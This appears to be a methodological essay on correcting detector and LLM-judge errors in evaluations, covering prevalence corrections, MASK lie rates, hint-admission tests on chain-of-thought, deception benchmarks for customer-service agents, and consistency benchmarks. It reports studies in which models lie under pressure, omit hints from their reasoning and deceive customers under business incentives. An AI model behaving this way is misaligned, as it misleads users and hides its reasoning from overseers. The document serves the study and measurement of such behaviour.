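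Weighting each label by the number of outputs it represents fixes this on average. But a sample of 200 rejected outputs contains only 0.4 missed matches on average, so most samples contain none and the estimated sensitivity is 100%. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which uses model predictions to choose what people label, found a similar weakness on a dataset of rare events, where its intervals missed the true value far too often.

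### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. It subtracts the human rate from the detector's rate on the labelled outputs, then subtracts that gap from the raw rate. In a typical random sample of 400 outputs, the detector would accept 27 and people would accept eight. The gap is 19/400, or 4.75 percentage points, which lowers the raw rate of 6.7% to a corrected rate of 1.95%.

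A later version, PPI++, reduces the detector's influence when its verdicts are a poor guide to the human labels:

corrected rate = human rate + λ × (raw rate on all outputs − raw rate on labelled outputs)

A weight λ of 0 uses only the human labels, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI. In the example, the weight that minimizes the variance is about 0.26.

The next table compares the methods using the variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026). It keeps the same detector, with 10,000 judged outputs and 400 random labels. The figures are half-widths of 95% intervals, in percentage points.

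| Method | True rate 2% | True rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| PPI | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| PPI++ | 1.2 | 2.7 |

At a true rate of 2%, the Rogan-Gladen correction and PPI are both less precise than using the 400 human labels alone, and PPI++ is only slightly more precise. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), PPI++ reduces the number of human labels needed by roughly the squared correlation between the detector's predictions and the human labels. That is about 23% here, so 400 labels with the detector give about the same precision as 510 without it.

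Lee, Zeng and colleagues work out when the Rogan-Gladen correction beats human labels alone, assuming an unlimited supply of outputs for the detector. If the detector's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the correction is better for true rates between 17% and 83%. At a true rate of 2%, sensitivity and specificity would both have to exceed 98%.

Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples, as long as the labels are a random sample and the detector is imperfect. Rogan-Gladen uses the labelled outputs only to estimate error rates, although the number of them that matched is also evidence about the true rate. When they used LLM judges to predict which chatbot answer people preferred, with about 40 to 50 labels per comparison, 90% intervals averaged 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan-Gladen and 27 to 30 points for PPI++. J was only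 0.14 to 0.46 in those tests, so the gap would be smaller with a good detector.

### When the methods fail

PPI requires the labelled outputs to have the same match rate as the full collection. Suppose half the labelled outputs match. The detector accepts 47.5% of them, an undercount of 2.5 points, so PPI raises the rate from 6.7% to 9.2%. PPI++ does worse and gives about 17%. The Rogan-Gladen correction still gives 2%, because sensitivity and specificity do not depend on the match rate.

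Rogan-Gladen instead requires the detector to have the same error rates on the labelled outputs as on the rest. A labelled set full of hard pairs breaks this assumption, because the detector's specificity will probably be lower on denials and changed dates than on ordinary outputs. PPI would also fail with such a set. If the labelled outputs are a random sample of those under evaluation, both methods are valid, and PPI++ is usually the better choice.

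PPI++ uses the labels to estimate the weight as well as the rate. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that with few labels, this can make it do worse than human labels alone. For normally distributed data, PPI++ does better only if the correlation between predictions and labels exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of labels. This threshold is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.05 for 400. Intervals also tend to be too narrow when the same labels are used to estimate the weight and the variance. As a remedy, Mani and colleagues estimate the weight on one half of the labels and the rate on the other, then swap the halves and average the results.

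Rare claims cause a more basic problem. If a claim's true rate is 2%, about two thirds of random samples of 20 outputs contain no match. For those samples, PPI++ would estimate a rate of exactly 0%, and the usual formula would give an interval of zero width.

These intervals also assume independent outputs, which is wrong if the evaluator samples many answers to each prompt. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports that PPI++ intervals contained the true value in only 25% to 54% of runs when frames from the same broadcasts were treated as independent. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend estimating uncertainty by resampling whole groups of related items, which here means keeping all the answers to a prompt together.

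### Comparing models

A detector's sensitivity can differ between models, because one may state a claim plainly while another words it indirectly or puts it in the middle of a long answer. Suppose two models both repeat the claim in 20% of their outputs. The detector's specificity is 95% for both, but its sensitivity is 95% for the first and 60% for the second. Their raw rates are then 23% and 16%.

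If the evaluator corrects both with the first model's error rates, the results are 20% and 12.2%. Dividing by J has widened a false difference of 7 points to 7.8 points. Correcting the second model's rate with its own error rates gives the correct 20%. For rare claims, a small difference in specificity is enough to mislead. If both models have a true rate of 2%, but specificity is 95% for the first and 93% for the second, the same mistake gives corrected rates of 2% and 4.3%.

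*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much larger error when two LLM judges graded answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw scores put it about 12 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind with one judge and 22 with the other. The intervals for all of these estimates excluded zero. PPI++ with separate labels for each model gave the right direction but overestimated the gap at about 14 points. This is an extreme case, because the judges were hardly better than chance on Gemma's answers, with J values of 0.09 and 0.18.

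Checking whether J differs between the models helps but is not enough. On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no clear difference in J, yet the shared correction still produced gaps of 6 to 9 points between models that were almost equally accurate. PPI++ also needs separate labels. Fiedler proves that making it unbiased with shared labels turns it into the Rogan-Gladen correction.

A judge's error rates can also change between versions of the same system. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, compared three LLM judges' verdicts on software fixes by 35 coding agents with test results. One judge, GPT-6 Sol, accepted between 2% and 69% of failed fixes, depending on the agent, and all three tended to accept a larger share of failed fixes from more capable agents. Correcting a new version's score with the previous version's error rates increased the average error in the comparison between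 the two versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

Judging code without running it is probably harder than matching claims, so the differences may be smaller in a recurrence test. But training can change how a model words its answers, so an evaluator should not assume the error rates are the same before and after training. Li recommends labelling current outputs from both versions on the same tasks. With 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge's verdicts narrowed the interval by only 5%, so most of the information came from the labels.

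If error rates vary with something visible, such as answer length, the evaluator can correct each group separately and then average the results, weighted by group size. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest this for short and long answers, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version of its method with separate error rates for each group. This approach requires enough labels in every group.

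### What to publish

Readers can check a recurrence rate, or recalculate it under another method, if the evaluator publishes the following:

- **The matching rule**, including its treatment of hedges, attribution and missing detail.
- **The detector**, with the full prompt, exact model version and settings, and any cutoff or filter.
- **The hand-labelled sample**, with each person's labels and an explanation of how the evaluator chose the pairs.
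- **The errors**, as counts of true matches, false matches, missed matches and true non-matches for each model and each type of pair.
- **The raw and corrected rates**, with the correction method, the sources of uncertainty in the interval, and whether the models share error rates.
- **Outputs without a verdict.** Rao and Callison-Burch reviewed 24 papers on LLM judges and found that they almost never explained how they handled refusals and invalid answers. If a judge flags 63 of 1,000 outputs and gives no verdict on 100, the rate is 7% without those 100, 6.3% if they count as non-matches, and 16.3% if they count as matches.
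- **The method of averaging.** If a model repeats one claim in 1% of 900 outputs and another in 50% of 100 outputs, the pooled rate is 5.9%, but the average over the two claims is 25.5%.
- **The range across detectors**, before and after correction.

Two detectors can report different raw rates without conflicting. A second detector with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity would report 11.7% in the first example instead of 6.7%, but correcting for each detector's errors gives 2% in both cases. If the corrected rates still differ by more than their uncertainty can explain, at least one detector's error rates are probably wrong for these outputs. The evaluator should then label more of the outputs on which the detectors disagree, and report the whole range of corrected rates until the discrepancy is resolved.

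## Effects on evaluations of honesty

Honesty evaluators don't know in advance which lies a model will tell, so they have to establish what it takes to be true, then check whether it says something different when a false statement would be useful. An error in matching claims at either step can lead them to record a lie the model didn't tell or miss one it did.

### How MASK counts a lie

Each of the 1,500 examples in MASK concerns one *proposition*, a sentence with a blank for a number or a yes-or-no choice. One example is "The US poverty rate in 2020 was {value}". Ren and colleagues use the following procedure:

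1. Give the model a pressure prompt, a realistic task in which a false statement would help someone, such as writing a press statement.
2. Ask the model neutrally about the same proposition three times. If the proposition has a yes-or-no blank, ask two indirect questions as well.
3. Have an LLM judge read each response and fill in the blank, or mark the response as giving no clear answer.
4. Check by program whether the neutral answers agree. If they do, their shared value is the model's belief. If they don't, the model has no belief on this proposition.
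5. Compare the belief with the value from the pressured response. If the two values differ, count a lie.

A simpler design would show the judge the belief and the pressured response together and ask whether they agree. Ren and colleagues rejected this as "unreliable and uninterpretable", without giving error rates for it. The result is hard to interpret because, if the judge only answers "different", nobody can tell whether it misread the press statement, misread the belief or applied a looser rule than intended. In MASK, a person can check the stored values to see which one is wrong.

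If the judge misreads one neutral answer, the neutral answers no longer agree, so the program records no belief and misses any real lie. Misreading the pressured response can also hide a lie, or it can make an honest response count as one.

### Models with nearly equal scores

To check the procedure, Ren and colleagues labelled every judge step by hand for 150 examples, then calculated the final results from their own labels. These matched the automatic results 86.4% of the time. The individual judge labels may be much more accurate than that, because the result for a yes-or-no proposition depends on six of them. If each label had an independent 2.4% chance of being wrong, and any error changed the result, the final results would match about 86% of the time.

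The agreement rate does not distinguish false lies from missed lies. If every disagreement were a false lie, the measured lie rate would be almost 14 percentage points too high, but if false lies and missed lies cancelled out, the average rate would be correct. With 150 examples, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 91%.

The table shows results for seven models. "Neither" means that the model was evasive or had no consistent belief, and the last column excludes those cases.

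| Model | Lie | Honest | Neither | Lies as a share of lies and honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% | 82% |
| o3-mini | 48.6% | 19.6% | 31.8% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.4% | 20.7% | 30.9% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 21.8% | 33.7% | 67% |
| GPT-4.5 | 43.5% | 27.2% | 29.3% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% | 21.6% | 50.4% | 56% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 25.8% | 36% |

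A difference of one or two points in the lie rate is weak evidence that one model lies more than another. Even with a perfect judge, the difference between two independent rates near 45% has a margin of error of about 3.6 points on 1,500 examples. The margin is probably somewhat smaller because the models answer the same examples. Fourteen of the 32 models in the full results have lie rates between 42.5% and 49.2%, so much of the middle of the ranking is uncertain.

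Judge errors add to this uncertainty if they are more common for some models than for others. Suppose two models both lie in 45% of examples, and the judge catches 90% of each model's lies. If it wrongly flags 8% of the first model's other responses and 12% of the second's, the measured rates are 44.9% and 47.1%. The hand-checked sample covers about five examples per model, far too few to detect such a difference in judge errors. The 36-point gap between Grok 2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is much too large for such a difference to explain.

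For some comparisons, how unclear answers are counted matters more than judge error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B have similar lie rates, but Llama gave no usable answer twice as often. If only lies and honest answers are counted, Llama lied in 56% of cases and Claude in 36%. Ren and colleagues defend keeping evasive answers in the benchmark's total because a model that always evades has told no explicit lies. They also acknowledge that a lie of omission counts as evasion, even though it can mislead the user.

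A low lie rate can also reflect a lack of knowledge, because a model without a stable belief cannot lie under MASK's rule. Llama 3.2 1B had the lowest rate, at 13.1%, but it held an accurate belief in only 23% of the examples, and small models often gave inconsistent answers to the neutral questions.

Ren and colleagues also ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a lie if any of the ten responses contained one. This raised GPT-4o's lying rate from 44.5% to 63.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 26.6% to 42.1%. Part of the increase could come from errors by the judge, because each additional response is another chance for a false match.

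### More recent MASK scores

Newer models score much higher. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an Anthropic model card, gives honesty rates of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 1.2-point gap between Opus and Sonnet is within sampling error.

When lies are rare, wrongly flagging even a small share of other responses as lies has a large effect on comparisons between models. If honesty is still one minus the lie rate, the measured lie rates are 4.6% for Mythos Preview and 9.7% for Opus. Suppose the judge catches every lie but wrongly flags 3% of other responses. The true rates would then be about 1.6% and 6.9%, so Opus would lie roughly four times as often as Mythos Preview, compared with about twice as often under the published rates.

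Later models don't necessarily keep gains in honesty. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often follows system prompts that tell it to assert something it knows is false, if it judges the harm to be low. MASK counts these assertions as lies, but an evaluator who treats them as the operator's words would not.

### Whether a model admits using a hint

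Another kind of honesty test examines the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The evaluator adds a hint to a question and checks whether the reasoning contains the target claim, which is in effect "The hint influenced my answer."

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 models on 498 multiple-choice questions, with hints such as a professor's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. The companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, published in March 2026, takes 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted wrong answer. Three classifiers read the same cases:

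- A list of 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found an admission in 74.4%.
- A pipeline that used the same patterns, then took a majority vote of three LLM judges on the cases they missed, found one in 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, found one in 69.7%.

The next table compares the pipeline with Claude Sonnet 4 for each type of hint. The "only" columns count cases in which only one classifier found an admission.

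| Hint | Cases | Pipeline | Sonnet | Pipeline only | Sonnet only | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 | 0.06 |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 | 0.11 |
| Question metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 | 0.36 |
| Improperly obtained information | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 | 0.35 |
| Information about the grading | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 | 0.42 |

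The choice of classifier also changes the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the pipeline, with 98.9%, and seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.67, but with only 12 models it could plausibly be as low as 0.16 or as high as 0.90.

### Separating the rule from the errors

Much of the disagreement comes from the matching rule. In a typical case, a model writes that a professor suggested B, works through the chemistry and reports that it also arrived at B. The text patterns accept this because they only require the reasoning to mention the hint. Sonnet rejects it because its rule requires the answer to depend on the hint, and the reasoning presents the answer as the result of independent analysis. Each verdict is correct under its own rule.

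*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* attributes the gap to this difference in rules, not to measurement error. The counts support that for the professor hint but not for every hint. Reasoning that presents a hint as a reason for the answer must also mention the hint in some way, so if both classifiers applied their rules perfectly, Sonnet would never flag an admission that the pipeline missed. It did so in only two cases with the professor hint, but in 722 cases overall, about 26% of all disagreements.

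Those 722 cases need another explanation. In one example, a model writes that answer D fits "the expected format". Sonnet classifies this as an indirect reference to the metadata, but the text patterns do not match it. Either the pipeline missed an admission or Sonnet reported one that isn't there. The cases have no human labels, so the published results cannot show which is true.

An evaluator could separate the two causes by having people label a few hundred cases twice, first for whether the reasoning mentions the hint, then for whether it presents the hint as a reason for the answer. Comparing each classifier with the human labels for its own rule would show the classifier's errors, and comparing the two sets of human labels would show the effect of changing the rule.

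The evaluator also has to decide which text to search. In a keyword analysis, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. So a user who sees only the answer would usually not learn about the hint, even if the model mentioned it in its reasoning.

### Reasoning that doesn't mention the hint

Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Written reasoning compresses a much more complicated computation, so an omission may only show that the reasoning is incomplete.

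The usual hint test classed at least 80% of cases as unfaithful in every combination of three small models, three datasets and three types of hint. Other tests were then applied to the cases that had failed. One replaces the reasoning with an ellipsis and checks whether the answer changes, which would show that the reasoning mattered. Another makes the model unlearn single reasoning steps. For some models, more than half of the failed cases counted as faithful by at least one of these tests.

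Their best evidence comes from an experiment in which they gave a model the original question without the hint, together with reasoning it had written when the hint was present. This made the hinted answer more likely, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint. So the reasoning carried some of the hint's influence and was not just a justification written afterwards.

This is a good objection to calling all such reasoning unfaithful, but an overseer who reads the reasoning to learn why the model answered as it did still won't find out about the hint. An evaluator can avoid the dispute by reporting the share of cases in which the reasoning mentions the hint and leaving out the word "faithful".

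Another of the paper's arguments depends heavily on the judge. Zaman and Srivastava sampled the reasoning many times and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* samples admits the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, that chance reached almost 90% for one model at 16 samples. They take this as a sign that single samples are often incomplete.

The judge agreed with the paper's labels on 80% of cases, but its precision was 36% and its sensitivity 31%. If all three figures describe the same sample, about 16% of the cases contained a real admission, so a judge that always answered "no" would have reached 84% agreement. Cohen's kappa would be about 0.22 and specificity about 89%. If errors were independent, a judge with that specificity that checked 16 samples containing no admissions would still report at least one 83% of the time.

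False matches are unlikely to explain everything, because the rate barely rose with the other two types of hint in the small models. But they could be more common with the professor hint, because the reasoning may mention the professor without stating that the hint affected the answer. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the ellipsis and unlearning tests on reasoning that contained none of the hint's words, and the results held.

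### How deception studies check their judges

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, which tests customer-service agents. A neutral question first checks that the agent knows the customer is owed something, such as a refund. The agent then talks to a simulated customer while its instructions give it a business reason to deny it. An LLM judge marks false claims and must quote the agent's words, and a program rejects any quotation that isn't in the transcript.

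Two people labelled 60 conversations, split evenly into a development set and a held-out set. To pass, a judge had to reach a kappa of at least 0.70 on both sets, with people rejecting at most 15% of its lie labels. Two of the five candidate judges passed.

Each judge then regraded stored conversations from three models. The last two columns show how far each judge's deception rates were from those of GPT-5.1, the study's main judge.

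| Judge | Kappa, development | Kappa, held-out | Lie labels rejected | Average difference | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (passed) | 0.80 | 0.83 | 9.3% | – | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (passed) | 0.84 | 0.92 | 2.4% | 6.8 points | 16.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.64 | 1.00 | 2.6% | 3.4 points | 10.4 points |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.0% | 6.4 points | 20.3 points |
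| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.58 | 0.86 | 11.0% | 4.6 points | 14.6 points |

A fixed standard is better than choosing a judge by reputation, but 30 conversations are too few to apply it reliably. One changed label can move kappa by about 0.07, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.64 on one set and a perfect score on the other. The deception rates from the two judges that passed still differed by 6.8 points on average, more than GPT-5.1's rates differed from those of any of the three that failed. Some of this difference came from Claude Haiku's badly formatted outputs, which the program counted as "no lie". Without them, the average difference was 5.4 points.

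With every judge, agents lied more when told to lie than when they only had an incentive to. This result was much more stable across judges than the rates of lying were.

KnownLieBench also has a matching problem that a better judge would not fix. The neutral question establishes that the agent knows about the refund, but the judge counts any false claim, including an invented fee or deadline. In those cases the evaluator hasn't checked that the agent knew the claim was false. Counting only lies from conversations in which the agent never told the customer about the refund or other remedy lowers the average deception rate from 21.9% to 14.7% under an incentive, and from 63.3% to 52.1% under instructions to lie. This narrower count is still imperfect, because those conversations can also contain invented fees. Agents made false claims in at most 2.1% of conversations without an incentive,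 so ordinary mistakes probably explain few of the lies.

*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) asks its judge, GPT-5 Nano, a broader question. The judge has to identify who would be misled, what false belief they would form and what evidence shows that the model acted deliberately. GPT-5 Nano had an F1 of 0.916 for deceptive responses against human labels. The published precision and recall imply a kappa of about 0.75, and people rejected about 6% of the judge's deception labels, so it would meet both KnownLieBench standards.

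However, that comparison leaves out responses that people labelled "unclear". Asad and colleagues also gave the same instructions to three other judges on 600 responses. GPT-5 Nano, the study's own judge, had a kappa of 0.63 with Claude Sonnet 5, 0.60 with GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.39 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna agreed best, with a kappa of 0.80, so the instructions can produce consistent verdicts, but GPT-5 Nano agreed less with either of them than they did with each other.

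Asad and colleagues accept that stricter judges would produce lower deception rates. A kappa of 0.39 is a good reason to publish the rates from more than one judge, especially when the judge has to infer intent. MASK avoids that inference by using prompts in which a false statement would plausibly mislead someone.

### Answers that affirm and correct

Even a careful reader may be unable to tell whether a response asserts a claim. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examines how seven models respond when a user mentions a false statement while asking for something else, such as search terms for an exam. The models pushed back in 65.3% of responses. In 29.4%, they both pushed back and affirmed the statement, usually affirming it first.

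In the bridge example, such a response might be: "That's an insightful point about corrosion closing the Arden Bridge in 2019, although some records may describe the cause differently." The praise suggests the claim is right, but the second half casts doubt on it without denying it. Two people applying the honesty rule could reasonably disagree about whether the speaker is committed to the claim.

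The rule for what counts as a correction has a large effect on the results. If any pushback counts, the models corrected 65.3% of the statements. If pushback counts only when the model doesn't also affirm the statement, the figure falls to 35.9%.

Labelling phrases is easier than labelling whole responses. The study sorts phrases into explicit refutation, indirect pushback, praise and confirmation. Pairs of native speakers agreed with each other at kappas of 0.80 to 0.89 in five languages, and an LLM labeller agreed with them at 0.67 to 0.78. The human figures may be too high in the four languages other than English, because those annotators started from suggested labels. Recording the phrases first still lets an evaluator try several rules for combining them, as fact grading does for the parts of a claim.

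Readers' beliefs are a poor basis for deciding whether a model has repeated a claim, because that test would count many explicit denials as repeats. In one experiment, 300 people rated false statements before and after reading a model's response. In English, participants rated the statement inaccurate 46.7% of the time after an explicit refutation, but only 28.7% of the time after indirect pushback alone. Readers often missed even a clear denial, perhaps because the responses averaged about 47 lines, with pushback in only two or three lines.

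### Chatbots that repeat known falsehoods

Some evaluations measure how often a chatbot repeats claims that fact-checkers have found to be false. The result depends on what the evaluator asks the chatbot to do and on what counts as repeating a claim.

In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) ask models to write articles about false claims. They count a response as spreading misinformation if the model writes the article and as a refusal if it declines because the claim is untrue. Annotators found this rule easy to apply and agreed on 97% of 100 responses. The LLM judge that labelled the larger collection was about 90% accurate.

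In that larger collection, Llama 3.3 70B wrote the requested article for 65.6% of English prompts about the United States and 83.3% of those about Eswatini. On MASK, the same model lied in 44.9% of examples. The rates differ partly because Khan and colleagues count an article regardless of what the model believes, while MASK counts a false statement as a lie only if it contradicts the model's neutral answers. Many of the claims in *To Lie or Not to Lie?* circulated in 2025, after Llama 3.3 was released, so the model may have been unable to know they were false.

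Some of the claims may be true. To cover 195 countries, Khan and colleagues replaced the original countries and people in the claims with others. One template is a request for an article about two cases of Marburg virus in a given country, and that claim could be true for some countries. An evaluator who wants to count repeated falsehoods would have to check whether each new version is false.

The rules cannot explain the whole gap, because the prompts also differ. MASK includes many tasks other than writing false articles. An evaluator could measure how much the rules explain by asking the model neutral questions about each claim, then applying both rules to the same saved responses.

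## Effects on evaluations of consistency

A consistency evaluation compares a model's statements with each other, so it needs no reference answer and, unlike an honesty evaluation, no measure of what the model believes. Without either, there is nothing to check the detector against, so if it misjudges whether two statements make the same claim, the error directly affects the consistency score.

### Three measurements with one name

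Evaluators use "consistency" for three different measurements:

- *Across rewordings*: does the model give the same answer when the evaluator words the question differently?
- *Across samples*: does it give the same answer when it gets the identical question several times?
- *Over a conversation*: does a later statement contradict an earlier one?

The first needs the same-answer rule, with a stated tolerance for missing detail. The second sorts answers into groups, as semantic entropy does, so it needs mutual entailment between answers, each read together with the question. The third needs a test for contradiction, because most statements in a conversation are about different things and should not match.

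The table applies these rules to pairs of answers to "When did the Arden Bridge close?" The same-answer rule here considers only the year.

| Pair of answers | Across rewordings | Across samples | Over a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In 2019" / "In March 2019" | consistent | inconsistent | consistent |
| "In March 2019" / "In June 2019" | consistent | inconsistent | inconsistent |
| "In 2019" / "I don't know" | inconsistent | inconsistent | consistent |

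### ParaRel

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, a benchmark of 328 sentence templates for 38 relations. Much of the work on rewordings builds on it. For example, "[X] premiered on [Y]" and "[X] originally aired on [Y]" are templates for the same relation. The evaluator fills in X, such as the television series *Homeland*, and the model picks Y from a list. Consistency is the share of template pairs for which the model picks the same Y. Nine templates make 36 pairs, so if the model picks the same Y for eight templates and a different Y for the ninth, eight pairs disagree and consistency is 78%.

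BERT-large, an early language model, scored 61% on a test of consistency. The much larger LLaMA 65B scored 71% on a revised version of the test, which Hagström, Saynova and colleagues presented in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form...* (2023).

ParaRel's scoring is stricter than its definition of consistency. Elazar and colleagues call answers consistent if they don't contradict each other, and allow a city in one answer and its country in another. But the score counts only identical answers as consistent. Hagström and colleagues found overlapping answer options in 12 of the 30 relations they kept. For example, the birthplaces include both Glasgow and Scotland, and the research fields include both biology and science. A model that picks Glasgow once and Scotland once is scored as inconsistent, although both answers may be true. Every model's measured consistency differed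 between these 12 relations and the other 18, but the two groups also differ in subject, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from missed matches.

Some entries in the original data also had two right answers. One listed the SNES-CD, a games console add-on, as a Sony product, and another listed it as a Nintendo product. Hagström and colleagues removed such entries because a model could alternate between two correct answers and look inconsistent.

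### Missed matches create false inconsistency

Suppose a fully consistent model answers a question ten times, and an evaluator compares the first answer with each of the other nine. If each comparison has a 3% chance of missing the match, and errors are independent, the probability that all nine are correct is 0.97⁹, or 76%. The model therefore appears inconsistent on about 24% of questions. Comparing every pair of answers takes 45 comparisons and raises that figure to about 75%.

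Errors on the same question often occur together, because an oddly worded first answer may fail all nine comparisons. If the nine always failed or succeeded together, the model would appear inconsistent on only 3% of questions. The actual share is probably between 3% and 24%.

If errors are independent, the miss rate would have to be about 0.6% or lower to keep the share of questions wrongly marked inconsistent below 5%. McCabe and colleagues found that the NLI model they checked missed 11% of matches and the LLM missed 20%. An evaluator can reduce the problem by reporting the average share of matching pairs (97% in the example) instead of the share of questions with any mismatch.

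In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) pressed models to accept a false answer to a question the models had answered correctly, then asked the question again in a fresh conversation. Their strict grader marked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B wrong on 8 of 62 questions. Three of those eight answers were correct, but the model had given them in full sentences and the grader accepted only a short value. Counting those three as correct would raise the model's score from 87% to 92%.

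Searching each response for the right answer would be an unreliable fix. A fourth response gave Iraq as the location but also mentioned Ramadi, a city in Iraq, so a search for "Ramadi" would have counted it as correct.

### False matches hide real changes

One missed match is enough to make a consistent model look inconsistent. False matches hide a change only if the detector accepts every changed answer as a match. If one of ten answers changed and the detector accepts 20% of non-matches, it hides the change in 20% of cases. If three answers changed and the detector's errors are independent, it hides all three in less than 1% of cases. But the three answers may contain the same mistake. If all of them say 2018 instead of 2019 in otherwise identical words, a detector that overlooks the digit will miss all three.

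Scoring consistency by word overlap can even reverse the ranking of systems. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) tested systems that search for documents and then answer from them. Each question had several rewordings, and the study scored how similar the answers were, once by word overlap and once with an LLM judge that compared the information in them. The table shows both scores, out of 100, for two sets of questions with long answers.

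| System | Natural Questions, overlap | Natural Questions, judge | ELI5, overlap | ELI5, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.2 | 53.2 | 8.6 | 62.8 |
| Trained on reference answers | 37.1 | 36.2 | 15.3 | 40.8 |
| Trained for consistency | 22.8 | 59.3 | 14.6 | 72.7 |

The system trained on reference answers was the most consistent of the three by word overlap but the least consistent according to the judge. Its answers presumably shared a style but varied in content. The two scores, 8.6 and 62.8, use different scales, so the gap between them does not show how many matches word overlap missed. Still, the reversed order is a good reason not to rely on overlap for long answers.

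Two long, correct answers to "How can I save money?" may give entirely different advice without contradicting each other. They would still fail a rule that requires both answers to contain the same information.

### Separating rewording from other causes

A model that samples its words at random can give different answers to two wordings of a question by chance. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) had a Qwen model answer two wordings of each of 1,500 ParaRel facts, 16 times per wording. They used an LLM judge to group the answers by meaning and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. Confidence differed between the two wordings by 0.163 on average.

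Much of that shift could be chance. If the largest group's true share of a model's answers is one half, its measured share would differ by about 0.14 on average between two sets of 16 answers to the *same* wording. Matta and colleagues attribute the shift to sampling answers separately for each wording.

Their measure can also miss a complete change of answer. Suppose a model says in all 16 samples that the painter Anne Redpath died in Edinburgh, then says London in all 16 when the question is reworded. Its confidence is 1 both times, so the shift is zero. An evaluator has to compare the answers themselves as well as the size of the largest group.

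The control that Bellibatlu and colleagues used for judge prompts also works here. The evaluator asks the original question twice as often and compares one half of the answers with the other. If 94% of pairs match within one wording and 86% match between wordings, the rewording accounts for about eight percentage points of the disagreement. Missed matches lower both figures, so they largely cancel out in the difference, unless the new wording also changes the length or style of the answers.

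The study of document-searching systems avoided random sampling by always taking the model's most likely next word. But rewording a question could also change which documents the system found. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, consistency according to the judge was 77.8%. It rose to 88.5% when every wording came with the same documents, so about half of the measured inconsistency came from the search.

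### Checking that the question stayed the same

If a rewording changes the meaning of a question, a different answer is correct. If one of nine templates has this fault, a perfectly consistent model would give different answers for 8 of the 36 pairs of templates.

ParaRel's templates follow Bhagat and Hovy's loose definition of paraphrase, and some of them call for different kinds of answers. "[X] was born in [Y]" suggests a city, while "[X] is native to [Y]" could just as well suggest a country. Elazar and colleagues had graduate students judge 156 pairs of filled-in templates that were meant to be paraphrases and 61 pairs that were not. The students agreed with the intended label for 95.5% of the first group and 98.3% of the second. These figures are probably a little high, because the students had to relabel a pair whenever their first answer differed from the intended one.

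In a study by Dutta and colleagues, two authors audited 690 questions for twelve possible faults, including rewordings that changed the meaning. Only 457 questions passed every check. The auditors agreed on whether a rewording kept the meaning for 99.7% of one set of rewordings and 98.7% of another. Kappa was zero both times because they gave almost every rewording the same label, so the figures are weak evidence of how well they would agree on a doubtful rewording.

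The auditors disagreed more about the original questions. They agreed on whether a question had a single, unambiguous answer in only 77% of cases, with a kappa slightly below zero. An ambiguous question can produce two right answers in any wording, so checking only the rewordings is not enough.

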